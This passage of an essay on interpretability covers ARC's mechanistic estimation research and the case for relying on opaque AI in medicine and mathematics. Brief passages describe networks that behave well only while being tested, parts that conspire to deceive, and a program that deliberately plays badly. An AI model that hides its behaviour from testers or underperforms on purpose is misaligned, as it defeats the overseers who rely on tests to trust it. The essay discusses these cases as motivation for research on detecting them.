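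ARC asks only that the estimator do as well as sampling, because some facts have no explanation. Suppose that a circuit has 100 inputs but only the first ten affect its output, and that it happens to output "true" for 49 per cent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An explanation can include the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter, but there is no reason for the 49 per cent, so the estimator has to check the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it will do only a little better than sampling. ARC expects much larger gains over sampling for trained networks, because training puts a lot of structure into them.

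### Why the explanation can't just be the answer

An earlier version of the principle required an estimate of only one average, and ARC noticed that it had a trivial solution. The explanation could just be the correct number, which the estimator would copy. This would be quick and accurate, but nobody would call it an explanation.

The context c prevents this, because the same explanation has to work for a random choice of c. If c consists of 100 true-or-false values, there are about 10³⁰ possible questions. An explanation of limited length cannot list all the answers, so it has to contain something the estimator can derive them from. Evans's 21 axioms for his toy language also let a reader derive the answers, though the language was small enough for a list to work too.

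The principle as stated also requires only that an explanation exists, which would be little use if nobody could find it. ARC therefore has a stronger version, "train and explain", in which a second program follows the network's training and builds the explanation as the weights change. This program must finish within a fixed multiple of the training time. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

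### What "mechanistic" rules out

ARC uses the word "mechanistic" in the third condition without formally defining it, but one of its examples illustrates the idea. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator must answer 100/2ⁿ, which counts the 100 known cases and assumes nothing about the rest. It can answer 1 only if the explanation includes a reason why the other inputs would also give 1.

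Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the rule that researchers should never assume that the behaviour they haven't seen is like the behaviour they have. The rule holds even after 100 identical results, which would convince most people, because ARC is worried about a network that behaves well whenever somebody is testing it. It applies to single units as well as to the whole network, and to anything complicated that researchers derive from the network.

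Winer also describes mechanistic methods as breaking a network down into pieces that cannot conspire. A single unit is too simple to deceive anyone, but units working together could, and studying them one at a time would not reveal it. The pieces therefore have to be independent of one another as well as simple.

People at ARC mostly agree on which methods qualify, but without a definition nobody can prove the principle or refute it. ARC hoped to replace the word with something that a computer could check. After n random runs, the expected squared error of sampling is V/n, where V is the variance. Adding up these errors for every possible n gives

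V × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

which grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which requires it to be only slightly faster than sampling. If that were true, AI systems could look for estimators with a finite total, and nobody would have to judge whether they were mechanistic.

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they checked in Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that measures an estimator's work by how often it queries the network, and makes the version that measures computing time very likely false. The test would also have accepted non-mechanistic methods such as quasi-Monte Carlo, which spaces its samples evenly instead of choosing them at random and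 often keeps the total finite.

The matching sampling principle still stands, because it requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. But its central word is still undefined. ARC had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now call that a strategic mistake, partly because they could have predicted that AI would soon be able to settle it.

### Networks before training

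ARC's clearest success so far concerns networks that have not learned anything. In May 2026 its researchers published a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights, without running it even once. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* summarises the results. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of the kind described earlier.)

In the first layer, a unit's average output is easy to calculate without trying any inputs. Suppose a unit receives two independent random inputs, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, multiplies them by 3 and 4, and adds the results. The total also follows a bell curve with an average of 0, but its standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit replaces every negative total with zero, so its average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.0.

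Later layers are harder because units in the same layer share their inputs, so their outputs are related and the totals in the next layer no longer follow a bell curve exactly. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, tracks both effects using numbers called cumulants. The simplest are averages, variances and covariances (which measure how two units vary together). The next measure how lopsided the totals are and how three units vary together. The method estimates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's. Including more cumulants makes the result more accurate but takes longer.

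For networks of a fixed depth with n units in each layer, the best version needs only about 1/n as much time as sampling to reach the same error. In tests with four layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling across a huge range of computing budgets, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. (They often took longer by the clock, because ARC had made no serious attempt to adapt them to the hardware.)

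The method did even better on rare events. Running a network N times gives almost no information about an event much rarer than one in N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than one in N to within 30 per cent.

The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and it doesn't yet work for trained networks, which are the ones people want explained. In a random network, ARC can ignore most of the complicated relationships between units because they are small. Training may make some of them large, and the method would then leave out what the network had learned. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. ARC still needs a way to update the explanation after each step of training, which it expects to be much harder.

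### Formulas against samples

To improve on this, ARC ran a public contest in 2026 with AIcrowd, which hosts such competitions. Contestants received random networks and had to estimate their average outputs within a fixed limit on computation, using any method they liked. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* strongly predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

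The main contest began with networks 32 layers deep and 256 units wide. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods of Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling. They were much more sophisticated than running random inputs. Several teams used a Kerdock design, a set of 66,048 directions that covers the possible inputs very evenly.

One participant reviewed the others' methods in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). Team Puffi's mechanistic estimator had 77 per cent less error than a standard form of cumulant propagation, but about eight times the error of the Kerdock method on the same networks. Another team replaced the approximations in a simpler kind of formula with the true averages and covariances at every layer. jamesrahenry explains that even with these true values the formula would have placed only about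 fifth, so better programming could not have raised it above that.

For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks half as deep and four times as wide, to help methods like ARC's. In September 504aldo, a contestant ranked about tenth, reported in *Everything we tried* that formulas now beat sampling by a factor of about 200, on a score that combined error and the amount of computation used. Submissions closed on 17 October. The public scores are provisional because the final ranking depends on a fresh set of networks, but a factor of 200 is too large to be explained by the choice of networks.

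ARC's prediction therefore held for wide networks and failed for deep ones, at least with the methods that contestants found in time. This agrees with the May results. The failure on deep networks doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, because a better mechanistic method might exist that nobody has discovered. But this also means that no contest could decisively refute the principle, which is a weakness.

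### Two bets

Christiano thinks ARC's success depends mainly on two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour.

Christiano considers it very likely that explanations exist. If a simulation of billiard balls left more of them on one side of the table than anyone expected, physicists would assume there was a reason and keep looking until their calculations agreed with the simulation. He says people have eventually found an explanation in essentially every such case. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a form of this belief the "no coincidence principle".

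The record may look better than it should, because people remember the puzzles they solved and choose ones that look solvable. But ARC's bet allows an explanation to be as long as the network and to leave pure chance unexplained, like the circuit's 49 per cent. The bet is therefore much safer than the conjecture that people can understand what networks learn.

Christiano gives the attempt to find explanations a less than even chance of success, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. He argues that it might work because people discovered thousands of mathematical phenomena by hand and then explained them by hand. Much more complicated behaviour is now found through training, which adjusts weights in small steps, so perhaps a similar search could find the explanations.

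AlgZoo is evidence against this. One of its networks, with 432 weights, takes very little compute to train, but ARC's researchers have failed to explain it despite substantial effort. They worked largely by hand, whereas Christiano is betting on an automatic search that nobody has designed yet. The random networks don't help decide the question either, because no search produced their behaviour.

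### When the parts are not independent

A deeper objection is to ARC's assumption that conditions are independent when it knows nothing about how they are related. In the example of the catastrophe detector, suppose that the three conditions have a hidden common cause, so that whenever the first holds, there is a one in ten chance that the other two also hold. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻⁷. Assuming independence would give 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of 100 billion.

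ARC would answer that a good explanation includes the common cause, and that the estimate changes once somebody finds it. But then the estimate is only as reliable as the search for connections. Independence is also a riskier assumption for a trained network than for the digits of π, because training adjusts all the parts together to produce a result. Wrongly assuming independence matters most for rare events, since few sample runs would reveal the mistake.

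Whether parts look independent also depends on how an explanation divides up the network. In the network that adds numbers on circles, most of the main layer's 512 units follow one of five circles. An explanation that treated the units as independent would need corrections for a great many of the roughly 131,000 pairs of units, while one that started from the circles might need very few. The matching sampling principle does not include a way to choose between such divisions.

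A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* raised a related concern. The commenter asked ARC to improve and test the assumptions behind its statistical analysis instead of treating its approach as the foundation for a universal theory of interpretability. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda it had received.

ARC's idea for choosing the language is that an explanation could describe a more structured kind of randomness, from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. For the addition network, the weights might be random except that they are arranged around five circles. Something would still have to discover the circles, so choosing the language also depends on the bet that explanations can be found.

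### Is it understanding if nobody can read it?

Another commenter asked Christiano what ARC's explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it should predict how often the program would beat another from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. It should also help to find positions where the program goes wrong. If the program decided not to play well in certain situations, its estimated chance of winning in them would fall. But nobody would learn from the explanation that the program "is not trying", or what the rules of chess are.

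The estimator has to do more than predict, because it must derive its answers from how the network works, including answers about situations that have never come up. Copying stored answers would fail on new questions, and extending a pattern from past cases would break the rule against sampling. Many teachers test a student's understanding in the same way. Michie's standard for machine learning also judged an explanation by what its recipient could do with it, although he had human recipients in mind.

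An explanation of this kind is explicit knowledge in one sense, because it is a stored statement that the estimator uses, though only the estimator can read it. A computer can also read the network's weights and use them to produce the network's behaviour, but running the network gives only one output at a time. An estimator with a good explanation could predict the average output over more inputs than anyone could ever try.

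Nobody seems to grasp why the network does what it does. An estimator could put the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁸ without anything in it, or anyone using it, having a view about catastrophes. If the estimator were simple enough, people would understand it much as they understand the program that trains a network, without understanding the weights it produces. They would also have to choose the questions, and the explanation would not tell them about a danger they never thought to ask about.

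ARC seems to want people to understand at least the estimator. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, one of the contest's prizes goes to the method that most improves "our understanding" of the problem, and ARC is less interested in finely tuned constants and opaque code written by language models. Contestants produced plenty of both. Two teams found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times better, and jamesrahenry reports that nobody can derive the number. A language model wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, while 504aldo directed the work and checked the measurements.

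A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *AlgZoo* describes ARC's approach more cautiously, as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". The cautious description seems better. If ARC succeeds, people will be able to learn what a network is likely to do from a machine that derives the answer from the network's workings, but they may be no closer to saying how the network does it.

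## Must an observer understand a performer before relying on it?

Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They have treated mood disorders with lithium since the middle of the twentieth century and still aren't sure why it helps. Patients usually had good reason to rely on these drugs even though nobody could explain how they worked.

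People who rely on a trained network are often in the same position, and having ARC's estimates would not change that. The network's good record may be all they need to rely on it.

### When a good record is enough

In *What is Interpretability?* (2020), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher count the philosopher Alex John London among those who see no special problem with opaque medical AI, since human decision-makers raise similar issues. London argued in 2019 that careful trials in medicine are often more trustworthy than the theories meant to explain their results. Trials have contradicted plausible explanations for treatments. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they thought taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of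 lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which researchers hoped would protect them, but they developed the disease more often than those who did not take it.

It is worth asking engineers to explain why a bridge will stand, because they know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate whether a design will work. But in medicine, insisting on an explanation might mean choosing a less accurate test and missing more diseases.

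Durán and Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) develops a more general version of this argument for computer simulations. It starts from *reliabilism*, the view that people have good reason to believe something if their belief comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if they can't say how the process works. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compared such a process to a good espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine made today's by luck.

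On Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's results even though nobody could check all its steps. But they need reasons to think that the simulation is reliable, which can come from four sources:

- *Verification and validation*: verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations its builders chose, and validation compares its results with measurements.
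- *Robustness analysis*: researchers check whether models built in different ways agree. One team compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people while the other represented whole populations linked by travel.
- *History*: earlier uses of the method succeeded or failed.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge the simulation, which is weak evidence on its own.

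Each source has to be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

They think the theory can extend to other uses of computers, but it fits trained networks less well than simulations. A simulation starts from equations that people wrote down, so the program can be checked against those equations. Nobody wrote equations for what a face looks like, so a network that recognises faces can only be validated. Agreement between networks is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same examples, because they may all have picked up the same misleading pattern. The case for relying on a network therefore depends mostly on how well it has done and whether the next task is similar enough to the earlier ones.

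### A test on 629 patients' cases

The results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) are a strong example of a record of this kind. The system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents that play the parts of a medical team. They start with a short description of a patient, ask questions, order tests and revise their ideas. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores. The system correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist doctors who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency cases, it scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors scored 46.8 per cent.

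Chance cannot explain gaps this large, since 325 cases give a margin of error of only about four percentage points for the system's score. It is less clear how well the scores predict performance in a real hospital. Specialists or whole teams usually handle such difficult cases, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that the comparison did not include them. It also reports that the language model GPT-5 scored 78.9 per cent with only a short prompt, so most of the ability came from the underlying model rather than the arrangement of agents.

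Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes how the emergency cases were simulated from hospital records. If a record lacked the answer to a question, the program that supplied the information could invent one. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so some of the diagnoses used for scoring in the unreviewed records may also be wrong. The collection left out patients who had gone straight to intensive care, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's health would have improved.

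Researchers can address these doubts without looking inside the network. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system alongside their normal care and researchers will compare its advice with doctors' decisions. If the system does well there, and later trials show that patients benefit, the hospital will have much the same reason to use it that doctors had for prescribing aspirin before they knew how it worked.

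An overall score is less helpful when a system's answer differs from a doctor's for one patient. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who gets worse after first improving. The medical team suspects that the drug isn't working, but an AI model correctly suggests that a history of lupus has led to inflammation of the heart. A doctor who knows only that a system is right four times out of five cannot tell whether it is right this time. The suggestion of lupus gives the doctor something to check, and it would be worth checking even if the model had reached its answer in some other way, as models sometimes do.

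A few hundred cases also reveal little about rare disasters. If a system made no dangerous mistakes in 325 cases, its true rate could still be almost one in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a dangerous mistake. (ARC hopes to estimate such rates from a network's structure instead.)

### Is there a double standard?

If doctors do not have to explain how their brains reach a diagnosis, it may seem unfair to ask this of a machine. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI overestimate how transparent people are. Loan officers, for example, may decide largely on their first few seconds' impression of an applicant and then give a respectable reason. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the argument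 like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, because nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing the grounds for it. A judge meets this need by stating the relevant facts and legal reasons, without describing any brain activity. They think an AI system should give the same kind of explanation, in terms of what it took to be true and what it was trying to achieve, and that a description of its weights would usually be no use to the person affected.

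People may demand more of machines because they think they understand one another better than they do. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues favour this explanation.

Hill attacks the second premise. Human decision-making is opaque in much the same way in everyone, and people have had a very long time to learn how it goes wrong. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes may fail in unfamiliar ways. They could also discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. Hill's most extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human would choose to do, however poorly we understand human brains.

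Hill also overstates the case by calling the hidden processes in people "safe". The rest of the reply is convincing, and a reliabilist can accept it. A bank that hires a new loan officer already knows a good deal about how loan officers go wrong, but it may know much less about a new model. A hundred copies of one model will also repeat the same mistake, while a hundred loan officers probably have different prejudices. The bank could therefore ask for more evidence about the model and still be applying the same standard to both, but it could get that evidence from further tests without reading the network.

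### Asthma and the watermark

The best argument for examining how a model works comes from models that scored well by methods nobody would have accepted. In the 1990s researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. Patients who also had asthma came out as lower risk, the result that made the project famous. Rich Caruana and colleagues described it in 2015, and Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* discusses it.

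The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and treated these patients more aggressively, often in intensive care, so they died less often than other patients. Suppose that 10 per cent of other patients die, while 5 per cent of asthma patients die with the extra care and 20 per cent without it. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a death rate of 5 per cent for asthma patients and 10 per cent for the others. If a hospital then sent the asthma patients home as low-risk, their death rate would rise from 5 to 20 per cent.

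The researchers noticed the problem because one of their models was a list of rules they could read. A neural network had been more accurate, but they decided against using it on patients. The network had probably learned the same pattern about asthma, and it might have learned others like it that no one had spotted.

More testing on the same hospitals' records would not have exposed the mistake, because the asthma patients in those records had also received the extra care. Researchers would have needed data on similar patients who had gone without it, and they could not ethically withhold the care to get that data. They needed to know how the hospitals had treated the patients, but not how the whole network worked.

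London defends the model by arguing that it correctly predicted who would die under normal care, and that the mistake was to use it to decide who needed that care. This is a good diagnosis, but it is easier to make once someone has seen the rule about asthma. Hospital records contain too many facts about each patient for anyone to investigate how every one might mislead a model.

The horse classifier that relied on a watermark had a simpler fault. Its test pictures came from the same collection as its training pictures, so the watermark helped it score well on both. The researchers found the fault with a kind of saliency map, which highlighted the watermark. When they removed the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse.

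| | The asthma patients | The horse pictures |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer needed to know | Asthma patients had received extra care, which the model's predictions took for granted | The classifier was responding to the watermark |
| Would more tests on similar data have revealed the fault? | No | No |
| Would a different test have revealed it? | Yes, but only with patients who had gone without the care | Yes, with horse pictures from another source |

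The builders could easily have tested the classifier on pictures from another source, even without knowing about the watermark. Requiring every classifier to pass tests on data from elsewhere would therefore catch many such faults, but not those that the new data shared. If every hospital gives asthma patients extra care, records from a second hospital will confirm the mistake.

### Models that people can read from the start

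The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that people should not use opaque models for important decisions and then try to explain them. They should use models they can read from the start. One of Rudin's targets was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is secret. Rudin and colleagues found that a short set of rules predicted arrests within two years about as well. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is:

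- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences; or
- any age, with more than three earlier offences.

A defendant can check whether the court has the right age and record, and anyone can object to the use of sex.

Rudin also had a general argument against explaining an opaque model with a simpler one. If the simple model always gave the same answers, people could use it instead of the original. If it agrees 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about the original in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which.

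The pneumonia research supports Rudin. In the 1990s the team settled for a less accurate formula that doctors could inspect. By 2015 Caruana and colleagues had a readable model that was about as accurate as the opaque ones they compared it with. The model adds separate scores for factors such as age and asthma, so a doctor can see the misleading score for asthma and correct it.

A simple design does not always make a model easy to understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a formula for the risk of flu in which each factor has its own weight. Vulnerable people may be more likely to get vaccinated, so vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk depending on whether the formula also includes old age or a weak immune system. Someone could read every weight and still draw the wrong conclusion. A formula with thousands of factors, or a very long list of rules,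 may also be harder to follow than a small network.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies to Rudin that we accept human experts even though they often reconstruct their reasons afterwards. An approximate explanation can be useful if researchers know its limits and test what it suggests. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that approximations can make doctors more accurate when they work with an AI system.

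This defence is narrower than it first appears. Oh excludes explanations that do no better than chance, and cites research that puts many popular methods in that group. And if doctors use an approximate explanation because it has improved their decisions in trials, they are relying on its track record, which may justify their trust even if the explanation doesn't show how the model works.

Rudin's advice is hard to fault when a few meaningful facts, such as age and earlier offences, predict the outcome about as well as anything else. It is less useful for a system that questions patients about any symptom they might have. Nobody has a readable model that can do this as well as the opaque ones, so a hospital would have to choose between an opaque system and no system.

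### Proofs that nobody understands

In mathematics, people can rely on a result without understanding it or knowing the track record of whoever found it. When a proof is written in Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem is correct, whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

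The check applies to the theorem as written in Lean, so a person still has to make sure that it matches what they meant. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 for 2 − 3, because −1 isn't a natural number. Someone who forgets this could prove a theorem about the wrong kind of subtraction. But reading a statement and its definitions is usually far easier than reading the proof.

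Some results are easy to check even without Lean. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point, such as (x, y, z), into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can undo the first. To check a counterexample, a reader works out the determinant, sees that everything cancels except a nonzero constant, and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place. No map can undo that, because it could not send one point back to both.

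Chuma and colleagues report that the three-variable counterexample found with the AI model Fable can be verified with a brief calculation. Yet it looked like a "massive miracle" to the mathematician Terence Tao. The calculation shows that the terms cancel, but not why anyone would expect them to or how to find another example. Tao therefore wrote what he called a "digestion" of the counterexample, as an exercise for himself.

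Writing about neural networks, Erasmus and colleagues argue that a more complicated explanation is still an explanation, though people may find it harder to understand. They call the work of turning it into one people can understand *interpretation*. A calculation that nobody could have thought of may likewise be a complete proof that still needs interpreting.

Tao's wider complaint, as Chuma and colleagues summarise it, is that people who prompt an AI for a proof often cannot answer questions about it or give a talk, which leads to fewer seminars and collaborations and fewer newcomers to the field. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, wrote on Tao's blog that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem".

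In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them was only ever a proxy for understanding.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned this concern into a rule. Its committee's *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each paper submitted for 2027 needs a video in which an author explains the work. This is a sensible start, but an author could read out an explanation that a model had written. Live questions, which Tao says some prompters cannot answer, would be a better test.

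None of this is a reason to doubt the theorems. An engineer can use one as safely as if a hundred people understood its proof. Understanding matters more to someone who wants to teach the method or adapt it to a new problem. AI systems may increasingly do the adapting too, and the medallists' case would then depend more on what they think mathematics is for than on what it needs to advance.

### What can take the place of understanding?

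Few other tasks have a test as exact as Lean's. Where there is no such test, a hospital can test a system for particular uses and limit it to those, much as regulators approve a drug for particular diseases. Researchers can also read part of a network, as they did with the horse classifier. The table compares these substitutes for understanding.

| Substitute | What it covers | Where it fails | If conditions change |
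|---|---|---|---|
| Track record | Average performance on cases like the earlier ones | Rare disasters, and faults that the test cases share | The old record may no longer apply |
| Exact check | The particular answer, however the system found it | Tasks with no exact test, and statements that do not say what people meant | It still works, as long as the test still captures what people want |
| Limited scope | Uses that people have tested | Conditions that change without anyone noticing | It helps only if someone recognises the change and stops |
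| Partial reading | Faults that researchers look for and can recognise | Faults in the parts they have not read | It may show which changes will matter |

*Stop comparing spells* describes a case that is hard for all of them. A network gives a patient who looks well a 73 per cent chance of developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, within six hours. Hospitals have used such systems widely, and some of them have performed worse on data from outside the places where they were developed. The network may have detected an early sign of illness, but it may also have learned something about the original hospital, such as which patients its doctors tended to test. Nobody can check the prediction exactly until the six hours are up, and by then it may be too late to help the patient.

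A new hospital could run the system for some months without acting on its warnings and count how many were right. But that record might no longer be a reliable guide if its doctors changed how they order tests. Partial reading of the network is most valuable here. If researchers could show that the warnings depended on test orders, the hospital would know that such a change was dangerous before there were any results to count, even without understanding the rest of the network.

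Hospitals also need people who can notice when a system has started to fail, and relying on the system may make them worse at noticing. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. After a few months of routine AI assistance, the doctors found fewer of these growths when they worked without it. Hospitals may therefore have to make doctors work without the AI regularly, even if they find fewer growths on those days.
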